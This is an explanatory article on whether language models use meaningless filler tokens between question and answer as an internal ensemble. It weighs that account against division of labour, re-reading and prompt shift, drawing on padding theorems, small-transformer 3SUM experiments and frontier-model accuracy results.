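# Do Transformers Use Extra Token Positions as a Hidden Ensemble?

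## What an ensemble across token positions would be

Ensemble inference across token positions is a proposed explanation for why many recent large language models answer more accurately when meaningless text separates the question from the answer. The effect appears when the models must answer immediately, without written reasoning. The added text can be a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, and repeating the question works about as well. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) found that adding a count from 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

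Researchers call the meaningless text filler tokens. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The uplift is the gain in accuracy over the same prompt without the additions. On the ensemble account, the uplift comes from the model repeating the same computation many times at the extra positions, making somewhat different errors, and combining the attempts into an answer better than any one of them. Averaging ten readings from a poor thermometer improves on a single reading for the same reason. The account began as a guess, and at least three other explanations compete with it.

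### How a transformer lays out its work

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. They assign each input token a token position and run the same layers, with the same weights, at every position. Each position holds a vector, a list of numbers (sometimes several thousand or more) that at first encodes only the token. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers have no other connection, so a result from layer 5 can reach layer 30 only by staying in the sum.

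A layer has two parts. A small feedforward network, the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Attention is the part that carries information from one position to another, and it consists of many heads that run side by side. A head at position i forms a query from the vector at i and compares it with a key from each position j. The better the match, the larger the weight A_ij, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes a value v_j from each position, forms the weighted sum

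A_i1·v_1 + A_i2·v_2 + … + A_ii·v_i

and, after one more linear step, adds the result to the residual stream at i. The sum stops at i: a position reads itself and earlier positions, and nothing later. If the weights happen to be equal, the sum is the plain average of the values. A single head can therefore average over a hundred positions in one step, which matters a good deal for the ensemble idea.

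Because no position depends on a later one, the hardware can process a whole prompt at once. *Range* (2026), a paper on the software that serves language models, describes two phases. Prefill processes the prompt in parallel and computes the keys and values of every token at every layer. Decoding then produces the answer one token at a time. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the software stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and that each new token attends to the cached entries and adds its own.

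So the model still does computation at a dot between question and answer. The dot's column of activations passes through every layer, attends to the question, and produces keys and values. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explains that the filler positions do the computing, and the pass that produces the answer picks up the results by attending to their keys and values. The text of the dot carries no information. The same commenter draws an easily tested conclusion, that filler at the very start of a prompt should not help because it comes before the question and cannot attend to it.

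### Width without depth

In an essay on *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), Brendan Long explained that the extra columns cannot lengthen a model's longest chain of dependent operations. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so its input must come from the layer below. A result at layer 20 of one dot can go to layer 21 of the same dot or a later one, but it cannot go back to layer 19 of any position. Each step that depends on the previous one therefore uses at least one layer, wherever in the sequence it takes place. In a 60-layer model, a hundred dots add 6,000 cells where computation can happen, but the longest chain of dependent operations is still 60 layers long.

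Written reasoning, or chain of thought, avoids this limit. Each token the model writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer as input, and the next pass can use all its layers to build on that result. Long compares filler to making the layers wider and chain of thought to adding more layers.

Theorists have proved versions of this. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied a slightly idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers and a number of blank tokens that grows polynomially with the input length. Such models solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates include majority votes. To go beyond TC⁰, they had to add depth by repeating layers. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade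 (2025) proved that blank tokens let a model compute more functions, at least when the numbers inside it have a fixed precision. They also proved that, for any depth, some deeper padded model computes functions that the shallower one cannot. More recent work is consistent with these results. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends them to other kinds of attention and other widths, and identifies numeric precision and depth as the factors that matter. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and recurrence as sequential depth.

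These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow without bound. They do not establish which weights training produces, or what a particular model does with a hundred dots.

Despite this limit, extra positions can help on problems that look serial, as Greenblatt argued in reply to the depth argument. A model may be unable to perform a step in three layers at one position, but able to do it in three layers by spreading the work over many positions. Suppose a problem has ten dependent steps, and a single position needs eight layers for each. The whole chain then takes 80 layers, which is too many for a 60-layer model. If sharing the work across positions reduces each step to five layers, the chain takes 50 layers and fits. Greenblatt also states that filler cannot help when even the shortest chain of steps is longer than the stack of layers and no layer can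 do two steps at once.

Some serial procedures also have parallel substitutes. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers through a series of divisions, each of which depends on the result of the one before. With enough room, a model could instead try all the candidate divisors at once and keep the largest that divides both numbers. Long also allows for this kind of substitution: "do x, then choose y according to the result" can become "do x with every possible y, then discard most of them", though this wastes a lot of work.

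An ensemble would be another use of width, since it makes steps more reliable rather than faster. If a chain has three lookups that each succeed 60% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 22% of the time. Raising each lookup to 75% raises the chain to 42%. Modest redundancy at each lookup would therefore be enough to nearly double the score on a three-step question without adding layers, provided the model has layers to spare for combining the attempts.

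### The hypothesis and what it requires

The idea has two written sources, both tentative. In 2023 Kshitij Sachan, who was running filler experiments at Redwood Research, considered why parallel work might help on tasks such as adding up a list of numbers. He guessed that language models might add by some noisy procedure, and that filler might let them repeat the addition and average out part of the noise. He included this guess to show how strange it would be if filler helped on a wide range of tasks, and did not present it as something he believed. In the same text he mentions a looser variant, in which a model has several rough, independent heuristics and filler lets more of them run in parallel.

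The other source is a reader's comment on Greenblatt's multi-hop results, also on the Redwood Research blog. The reader could see why extra positions would help on tasks that split into parallel parts, but the multi-hop questions are chains. For example, a model must find Tesla's age at death before it can name the element with that atomic number. The reader suggested that repetition might make the task more salient to the model. Alternatively, the model might run the whole chain many times in parallel, with a low chance of success in each thread, and settle on an answer by a kind of internal majority vote. More threads improve the result as long as they reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

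Sachan's version averages a number and the reader's version counts votes, but both require the same three things. Many positions must try to compute the same quantity, which is a stronger requirement than many positions doing some computation. Their errors must be at least partly independent, because combining attempts that all make the same error doesn't reduce it. And some later part of the network must combine the attempts.

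Combining is the most plausible of the three. An attention head with even weights already computes an average. For a vote, each thread could add a little evidence for its own answer along a shared direction in the residual stream, and the sum would be the tally. Majority gates are part of the definition of TC⁰, so the architecture can count votes. Timing is a tighter constraint, because the answer position runs through the same layers as the filler. A result that is ready at layer 40 of the filler can reach the answer at layer 41 at the earliest, so attempts that finish near the final layer come too late to be used.

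Independence is harder because a trained transformer contains no noise in the usual sense. Its weights stay fixed between prompts, and the same prompt yields the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs. A chatbot's replies vary because the software randomly picks a token from the output probabilities after the last layer. Error inside the network must therefore mean the gap between the true value and the value at a given position. This gap differs from question to question, and possibly from position to position, in ways that look random because they depend on irrelevant detail.

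Crowding in the residual stream could plausibly make errors differ between positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about a hundred times as many neurons in the layers below as there are dimensions in the residual stream. Many values must therefore share the same directions, which is called superposition, and any component that reads one value also picks up traces of others. A position with a different mix of values in its stream would pick up different traces and so make different errors. Elhage and colleagues wrote about interpreting small models, not about filler, so the step from crowding to independent errors is an inference.

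There is also a strong reason to expect positions to share errors. They all use the same weights, and Long notes that neighbouring filler positions receive the same inputs except for the filler tokens themselves and the information about their place in the sequence. If the weights store the wrong age for Tesla's death, a hundred positions will retrieve the same wrong age. Mistakes in carrying a digit might vary more, so an ensemble should help more with unreliable calculation than with missing knowledge. Later positions can also read earlier ones, and a commenter on Greenblatt's earlier filler experiments suggested that this might let a model try something different from what it tried before. That would make the attempts more diverse, but the model would have to do more than repeat the same routine.

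### What averaging and voting can gain

How much an ensemble gains depends on how far its members go wrong together, and the arithmetic is short. Let n positions each produce an estimate of the same quantity. Let the errors have mean zero and variance σ² over the range of questions, and let the errors of any two positions have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances and n(n−1) ordered pairs:

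(1/n²)·[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Averaging over more positions shrinks the term (1−ρ)/n but leaves ρ unchanged, because ρ is the part of the error that all positions share.

It helps to ask how many truly independent attempts would do as well as n correlated ones. An average of m independent attempts has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of attempts:

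m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

With n = 100 and ρ = 0, the effective number is 100, and the typical error falls to a tenth of its size at a single position. With ρ = 0.12, about what physiologists have measured between neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex, the denominator is 12.88, so the effective number is about 7.8 and the typical error falls only to 36%. Adding more positions barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 8.3 here.

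| Attempts (n) | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.12 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

Suppose each attempt at a sum in Sachan's noisy addition has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and the model rounds its final estimate to the nearest whole number. A single attempt is right about 20% of the time, and the average of a hundred independent attempts is right about 99% of the time. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.12, the average of a hundred attempts is right only about 51% of the time, and adding more attempts can't raise that above about 53%.

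The formula also implies that an ensemble reaches half of its ceiling at n = (1−ρ)/ρ attempts, which is about seven when ρ is 0.12. If accuracy keeps climbing well past a hundred filler tokens, then ρ is very small (near 0.01), each attempt takes up many positions, or something other than an ensemble is producing the gains.

Voting behaves in much the same way. Take a yes-or-no question and 101 independent voters, each right 55% of the time. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are:

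P = Σ C(101, k)·0.55^k·0.45^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

This comes to about 84%. One weak voter has become a fairly good panel. (If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the panel is right 16% of the time, so voting makes a bad source worse.)

Voting helps less when the voters share errors. If all 101 copy a single judgement, the panel is right 55% of the time, no better than one voter. Partial sharing also removes much of the gain. Suppose each voter decides by the sign of a noisy score and is still right 55% of the time, but the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.12. The majority is then right about 63% of the time, and an unlimited number of voters would raise this only to 64%.

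The reader's majority vote has one advantage over this. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so the right one needs only a plurality. If a thread finds the right answer 20% of the time and each of sixteen wrong answers 5% of the time, a hundred independent threads will give the right answer about 20 votes and each wrong answer about 5. The right answer almost always wins, even though four in five threads get it wrong. But this advantage depends on the wrong answers being spread out, because if the threads all make the same natural mistake, the vote will select that mistake.

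### Three rival accounts

Under the division-of-labour account, different positions compute different parts of the problem. London and Kanade's proof gives a complete layout of this kind, in which each blank token stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit. The blanks are identical as text, and only their positional encodings, the signals that mark a token's place in the sequence, give them different roles. Each pair of transformer layers then evaluates one layer of the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction assigns each blank one combination of values for the variables in a logical formula. No position in these layouts is redundant, so losing one means losing part of the answer. The experimental basis for this account is Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's work with small trained transformers.

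The re-reading explanation is that tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the model encodes the start of a question without information about how it ends or what the task will require. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) says a second copy of a prompt helps because every token in that copy can attend to every part of the prompt. *PARTREP* (2026) describes later tokens as better grounded in the context, and reports that repeating only the less predictable tokens keeps most of the benefit.

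Merrill and Sabharwal prove a formal counterpart. For an input of n tokens, a one-way transformer with ℓ layers can reproduce the output of an ℓ-layer transformer without the one-way restriction if it gets ℓn blank tokens. The blanks form ℓ blocks of n, and each block reads the previous block's results from the layer below, so every token effectively sees the whole input. Because the blanks are ordinary padding rather than copies of the question, re-reading could in principle explain the effect of dots as well as repeats. The result also means the benefit need not end with the second copy, although the first full view of the question should bring the largest gain.

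Prompt shift is the least glamorous account. Extra tokens change the model's general state, whatever the question is, and the new state happens to suit the task better. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long strings of slashes between the system prompt and the question. Since these came before the question, they could not do any work on it. Six models nonetheless improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues trace the effect to the first layer. The slashes take a share of the attention weight, which scales down what each later token reads from the rest of the prompt, and their nearly identical values add a constant push in one direction:

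new attention output = λ·(old attention output) + shift

The change spreads out the activations in the MLP, so fewer of them are near zero. Shi and colleagues got similar gains by pushing near-zero activations outward directly, with no slashes in the prompt. This is decent evidence that a change in the model's internal state can help by itself. The gains are small, though, and an explanation of filler before the question may not apply to filler after it.

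### What each account predicts

The four accounts give different explanations for why extra tokens can raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy alone cannot show which one is right.

| | Ensemble inference | Division of labour | Re-reading | Prompt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with length | Fast at first, then flat as the effective number nears 1/ρ | Rises until every part of the problem has a position, then flat | Largest step at the first full view of the question, small steps after | No fixed relation to the size of the problem; may reverse |
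| Content at each position | The same quantity at many positions, with varying errors | Different quantities at different positions | A fuller encoding of the question | Much the same for every question |
| Removal of a single position | Slight loss, whichever position it is | Loss of one particular part, unless there are spare copies | Slight loss, except at informative tokens | Almost no loss |
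| Error correlation | Well below 1, and lower where the uplift is larger | No prediction, since positions do not attempt the same quantity | High, since later positions work from the same improved reading | No separate attempts to compare |
| Filler that cannot see the question | No uplift | No uplift | No uplift | Uplift remains |

Some rows separate the accounts better than others. Growth with length is weak evidence, because nearly any mechanism has diminishing returns. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) measured a gain that rises with length, flattens and finally declines, and all four accounts are consistent with that curve. The paper also found different intermediate values at different filler positions, which is stronger evidence because a pure ensemble does not predict it. A large loss from removing a single position would count heavily against an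 ensemble, but a small loss would fit three of the four accounts.

The bottom row isolates prompt shift, and the results differ by setting. Brauer and colleagues saw no uplift from filler placed before the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the uplift survived in one case, multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, even though the filler could not attend to anything before it. They also caution that inserted tokens change positions and attention patterns as well as the amount of computation, so every filler experiment involves some prompt shift.

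Error correlation is the row most central to the ensemble idea and the hardest to fill in. Measuring it requires a separate estimate of the same quantity from each position, over many questions, including some that the model gets wrong. Mixed cases make this measurement more necessary. For example, a model could divide a sum into two facts and still compute each fact at a dozen positions. Different positions would then hold different values, as division of labour predicts, and only the errors within each dozen would show whether the extra copies help.

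## Small transformers trained to compute over dots

The first transformers to make clear use of meaningless tokens were small models trained for the purpose. The best-known is a 34-million-parameter model that solves a matching puzzle over a row of dots, and it appears to compute different parts of the puzzle at different dots. This supports division of labour, although the training data strongly encouraged it. The work began as an attempt to explain why the large language models of 2023 benefited so little from filler tokens.

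### Early tests on language models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps because of its content or only because it gives a model more tokens to compute over. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter chat model's reasoning with "..." tokens on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the length from zero to that of the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark, and it fell slightly on some. Seven of the benchmarks left little room for a gain, since even real reasoning added less than five points. The result on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, is more informative because reasoning raised accuracy there from 28% to 43%, while dots did not raise it.

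Sachan's tests in the same year gave nearly the same result. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler. GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but showed no clear trend on three other mathematical tasks. One of those was adding numbers, where his guess about averaging out noisy addition should have applied most directly. The addition results were noisy, so they are only weak evidence against the guess.

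Perhaps nothing in these models' training had rewarded using such tokens. Goyal, Ji and colleagues tested this in *Think before you speak* (2023) by adding a pause token to the vocabulary. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. They inserted pauses at random places, making up a tenth of each sequence, and did not score the models on predicting them. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. The larger model beat a conventionally trained one on eight of the nine. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, a test of answering questions from a passage, but its GSM8K accuracy was only 8.5%, compared with 7.5% for the conventional model. When they added pauses only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and GSM8K accuracy fell. Using full stops instead of pauses did not improve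 the conventional model's results, as in the tests by Lanham and colleagues.

What the pauses do is less clear. Goyal and colleagues speculate that extra positions let the lower layers extract more precise and varied representations, which a higher layer can combine more reliably. This resembles an ensemble, but they did not look inside the models. The pauses probably don't help by letting the model re-read the question, because the fine-tuned models could already attend to it in both directions. On GSM8K, ten pauses worked best, and with fifty, accuracy fell back to the baseline. The accuracy of a pure ensemble should level off rather than fall, though many pauses might also interfere with attention.

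Gains from pause training also may not come from computation at the pauses. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed pauses between reasoning steps during fine-tuning, again without training the model to predict them. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average of 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that pauses change how the training signal reaches nearby positions, so that fine-tuning overwrites less of what the model already knew, and that this effect does not require pauses at inference. An experiment by Goyal and colleagues partly checks this. When they pretrained with pauses but left them out afterwards, they saw clear gains on only two of the nine tasks, which suggests that most of their improvement depended on the pauses being there.

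### 3SUM with and without dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small model from scratch on 3SUM, a task that seemed to need extra width. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit. The addition drops the tens, so 7 + 3 counts as 0.

Take the list 01, 10, 73, 27, and call the strings A, B, C and D. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both count as zero, so the answer is True. To find this without trying every triple, a solver can add each pair and look for the string that would complete it:

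| Pair | Sum | String needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes (D) |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes (C) |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes (B) |

No row depends on another, so six positions can compute the six rows at the same time. In the solution that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman describe, a dot attends to two inputs and adds them. In the next layer, the dot attends to all the inputs to check for the missing third. The answer position then attends to the dots and outputs True if any of them has a match.

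The model was a scaled-down Llama with four layers, trained on ten million examples. With six three-digit strings, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, which is close to chance on this data. The version without dots got five times as many passes through the training data, so it did not fail for lack of training.

To check that the model used the dots for relevant computation, the researchers took a model trained on fourteen strings and 184 dots, froze everything except the final attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. As a control, they repeated the test on one-digit inputs, which the model can solve without dots, and 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

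The flattening of that first curve looks a little like the diminishing returns of an ensemble, but division of labour also predicts it. Fourteen strings make only 91 pairs, about half the number of dots. A model doesn't need to check all 91, because every matching triple contains three pairs and checking one of them is enough. If the model splits the strings into two groups of seven, any three strings must include two from the same group, so the 42 pairs within groups are enough to catch every match. Dividing the work therefore leaves dots to spare, and the spare dots are not evidence of repeated attempts.

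The solution also differs from an ensemble in what the positions hold and how the model combines them. The dot for A + B holds 11 and the dot for C + D holds 90, so averaging them would be meaningless. The answer is True if *any* dot has a match. With twelve strings and one matching triple, only 3 of the 66 pairs have a match, so a majority vote would wrongly give False. An ensemble of complete attempts would have had only weak attempts to combine anyway, since a model without dots is barely better than chance at this length.

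The evidence for division of labour is indirect, because Pfau, Merrill and Bowman did not read out the sum at each dot. It comes from the structure of the task, the test with fewer dots, and the way they had to train the model. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained a written chain of thought that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, like the second column of the table. The written examples gave the model a correct value to learn at each step, in a form it could carry over to the dots.

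Without that help, models that saw only dots in training stayed at about 71% in all three runs on fourteen strings, no better than with no dots. Training on a more human-like chain of thought did not help either. This chain worked through the candidate triples and checked the second digit only if the first digits added up to zero, so later steps depended on earlier ones and the model could not use the dots to do them in parallel. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots did no better on the dots. The ninth model solved the task but still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it was hardly using them.

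The models trained on dots alone could make repeated attempts and pool them, but they gained nothing from the dots. This may be only weak evidence against a hidden ensemble, because pooling would help little when each attempt is nearly useless, as it is for 3SUM at this length.

A second task in the same work is closer to re-reading. The model had to count the pairs of strings that add up to zero, but the digits were shifted by amounts that depended on a code at the end of the list. Because the code came last, the model couldn't decode any string at its original position. The filler repeated the shifted strings, with dots in between, so the model could decode each copy as it reached it. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with this filler, 78.7% without it, and 95.1% with a written chain of thought. Small transformers can evidently learn to use extra positions in more than one way, depending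 on what helps with the task.

### Decoding the replaced reasoning

In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same design. This method multiplies the activation after each layer by the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a score for each vocabulary token. The resulting scores show which tokens rank highest at that layer.

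In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens at the filler positions were mostly digits, as in a written chain of thought. Dots began to rank first in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4, where the digits had mostly dropped to second. Bharadwaj then changed the decoding procedure to output the highest-ranked non-dot token whenever a dot ranked first. This produced a readable chain of reasoning without hurting the model's final answers. Replacing the dots with random tokens gave much worse results.

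So the model represents something like the missing reasoning at the dots, with different steps at different positions. This fits division of labour better than an ensemble, which would show the same quantity repeatedly. The result does not establish that the answer depends on those tokens. Half of the training examples taught the model to write a chain of thought after the same kind of question, and this training could leave digits ranked second whether or not the model uses them. Bharadwaj did not alter the activations at the dots to see whether the answer changed.

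Another problem with the decoding test is that it feeds each recovered digit back into the model, so the next position receives written reasoning instead of a dot. A good final answer then shows that the model can write out a chain of thought, which it had learned to do in training.

The task also makes it doubtful that this model needed its dots. Its inputs had seven three-digit strings. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that dots gave no advantage with six such strings, and that with eight strings they helped only when the strings had at least six digits. Bharadwaj's training data also used the step-by-step chains that had failed to carry over to dots in Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's experiments. The rank-two digits are good evidence that traces of reasoning can survive beneath filler, but much weaker evidence that the model was reasoning at the filler positions.

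### What the theorems establish

The theorems about filler compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path, and its size is the number of gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the depth stays fixed and the size grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. 3SUM is in AC⁰ because a small fixed circuit can check each triple and one large OR gate can combine the results.

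Parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is outside AC⁰ but inside TC⁰. TC⁰ circuits can take majority votes, which are a special case of threshold gates. A threshold gate switches on when more than a set number of its inputs are on.

London and Kanade proved that a transformer with fixed numerical precision can compute only part of AC⁰ without pause tokens, but all of it with polynomially many. This is because the work a fixed-depth model can do on n tokens is limited by a fixed power of n, and some problems in AC⁰ need a higher power. If the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, transformers with polynomially many pauses match TC⁰ exactly. London and Kanade could not prove that pauses add anything in that case, because the proof would need limits on TC⁰ circuits that were still an open problem.

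Merrill and Sabharwal reached TC⁰ by way of logical formulas, and 3SUM is a simple example of their construction. The task is to decide whether there are inputs i, j and k that add up to zero. With n inputs, there are n³ ways to choose the three values, and each blank token is assigned one of them. The blank looks up its three inputs and checks their sum. To determine whether a suitable k exists, it then attends equally to the n blanks that share its i and j, and computes the fraction that succeeded. A single success gives 1/n, so the model tests whether the fraction is above 1/(2n). To test whether a majority of the k values succeed, it would use a cut-off of one half.

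This construction uses averages to count. With a thousand inputs, the cut-off of 1/2,000 ensures that a single success among a thousand blanks registers. An ensemble averages for the opposite reason, to keep one stray value from affecting the result. The weights in the proofs are chosen to make each step come out right, so the proofs involve no random error and no repeated attempts. They give no reason to expect an ensemble, though they do not rule one out.

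The layouts also depend on positional information, which determines what each blank computes. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* requires the number of bits at each position to grow at least with the logarithm of the sequence length, the growth needed to tell the positions apart. Ensemble members could all run the same routine without this information if something else made their errors differ.

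London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity, and the models had the same difficulty learning as in the 3SUM work. When trained only on the final answer, no model beat chance at any length. London and Kanade therefore gave each pause its own label, training the j-th pause to report whether the input contains at least j ones. For the input 10110, which has three ones, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Alternately adding and subtracting them gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. The scheme has no redundancy, because if one pause gets its label wrong, the sum changes by one and the answer flips.

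The parity results help separate division of labour from re-reading. Without pauses, accuracy fell to chance by the time inputs reached 100 bits. London and Kanade then let every token attend to the whole input, which should provide most of the benefit of re-reading, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits. The model with pauses did better still, even though it kept the usual one-way attention. Extra workspace therefore seems to help in its own right, at least when the model is trained to use it.

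The theorems don't establish what models learn in training. London and Kanade thought language models were unlikely to learn to hide much computation in pauses, because ordinary reasoning data is mostly sequential. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman expected filler use to emerge if natural text contained enough parallel examples. According to Brauer and colleagues, recent frontier models do benefit from filler on multi-hop questions without any training aimed at it. Models can therefore benefit from filler without being trained on labels for each position, and such models may not necessarily divide the work as the 3SUM model does.

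## Frontier models given padding or a repeated problem

Much of the evidence that models can use filler without being trained to comes from experiments at the end of 2025. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had a range of language models answer mathematics problems with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's flagship, got 45% of competition problems right when given each problem once with no filler. It got 51% right when either filler or more copies of the problem came before the answer. The gain is too large to be chance but small for hundreds of extra positions, which limits what kind of ensemble could be at work.

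### Competition problems and arithmetic

Greenblatt could not use the standard competition sets because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised them. It answered 80% to 90% of those problems correctly without reasoning, however hard they were. He collected 907 easier problems instead. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest came from obscure Hungarian school competitions. One problem is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. He also generated 3,000 arithmetic expressions, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, and used 600 of them for some comparisons.

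Each prompt began with ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that they could not write out reasoning first. The filler was a count from 1 to some number, placed after the problem. The table gives the percentage of competition problems that selected models got right.

| Model | Bare problem | Five copies | Count to 300 |
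|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2 | 21.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9 | 26.1 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |

For Opus 4.5, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million tries. The wording of the filler hardly mattered for this model. Rows of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that printers use as dummy text, gave 51%. Other models may be more sensitive to the choice of filler, since Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models and found that the most helpful filler varies between them.

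Greenblatt's problems are heavy on arithmetic, and he could not tell whether the extra tokens help with anything else. Performance on word problems also improved, but a model may get a word problem wrong because of its arithmetic, even when a person would find that arithmetic easy. Arithmetic is at least a favourable setting for an ensemble.

### Filler that the prompt announced but did not contain

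The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem before answering". A reader of the post suspected that this sentence did the work, by signalling that the situation called for a correct answer. Greenblatt tested several wordings on Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler, no announcement | 45.2 |
| Filler announced as extra space | 51.1 |
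| Filler with no announcement | 50.4 |
| Filler announced as "distractor tokens" | 51.1 |
| Filler announced, none supplied | 45.8 |

Announcing the filler without including it raised the score by 0.6 points, or about five problems out of 907. The filler tokens themselves accounted for nearly all of the gain, even when they were described as a nuisance.

This counts against one form of prompt shift, in which the model takes a hint from the instructions. It does not rule out a change in attention like the one Shi and colleagues produced with unannounced slashes. Placing filler before the question is the better test of that, and Brauer and colleagues found that it did not improve performance.

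### Growth and decline with length

More filler helped up to a point, after which accuracy levelled off or fell.

| Count up to | Opus 4.5, competition (%) | Opus 4, competition (%) | Opus 4.5, arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 | 37.0 | 46.8 |
| 30 | 49.0 | 41.1 | 56.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 55.5 |
| 3,000 | 50.2 | 40.6 | – |

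Padding with a count to 30 gave Opus 4.5 about four fifths of its best arithmetic gain and three fifths of its best competition gain. The small differences further down the columns mean little, because the reported p-value for the competition gain implies a standard error of a little over one point. Scores of 51.0% and 51.5% are therefore indistinguishable.

Almost any mechanism could produce the rise and plateau, but the decline is hard to explain with a pure ensemble, as it was for Goyal and colleagues' pause tokens. If the positions divide the labour, longer expressions should keep benefiting from filler after shorter ones have stopped, because they have more parts to assign. Separate curves for each length could test this, but Greenblatt's results combine expressions of all lengths.

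Adding a count to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, while giving it ten copies of the problem raised the score to 68%. The drop may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Google offers no way to switch off this model's reasoning, and Greenblatt explains in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that he marks any Gemini response containing reasoning as wrong. He adds that some amounts of filler or repetition make such responses much more common. On the competition problems, a count to 300 raised the same model's score by seven points.

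### Which models benefit

Claude Opus 3, released in early 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain, though Greenblatt had results for it only with repeats. To compare models of different ability, he converted their scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the number of minutes a strong secondary-school student would need for a problem that the model solves about half the time. He saw a fairly sharp capability threshold above which repeats lengthened the time horizon by a roughly constant factor of about 1.3, and below which they had no effect. The benefit from filler seemed to grow more gradually with capability until it reached the same level.

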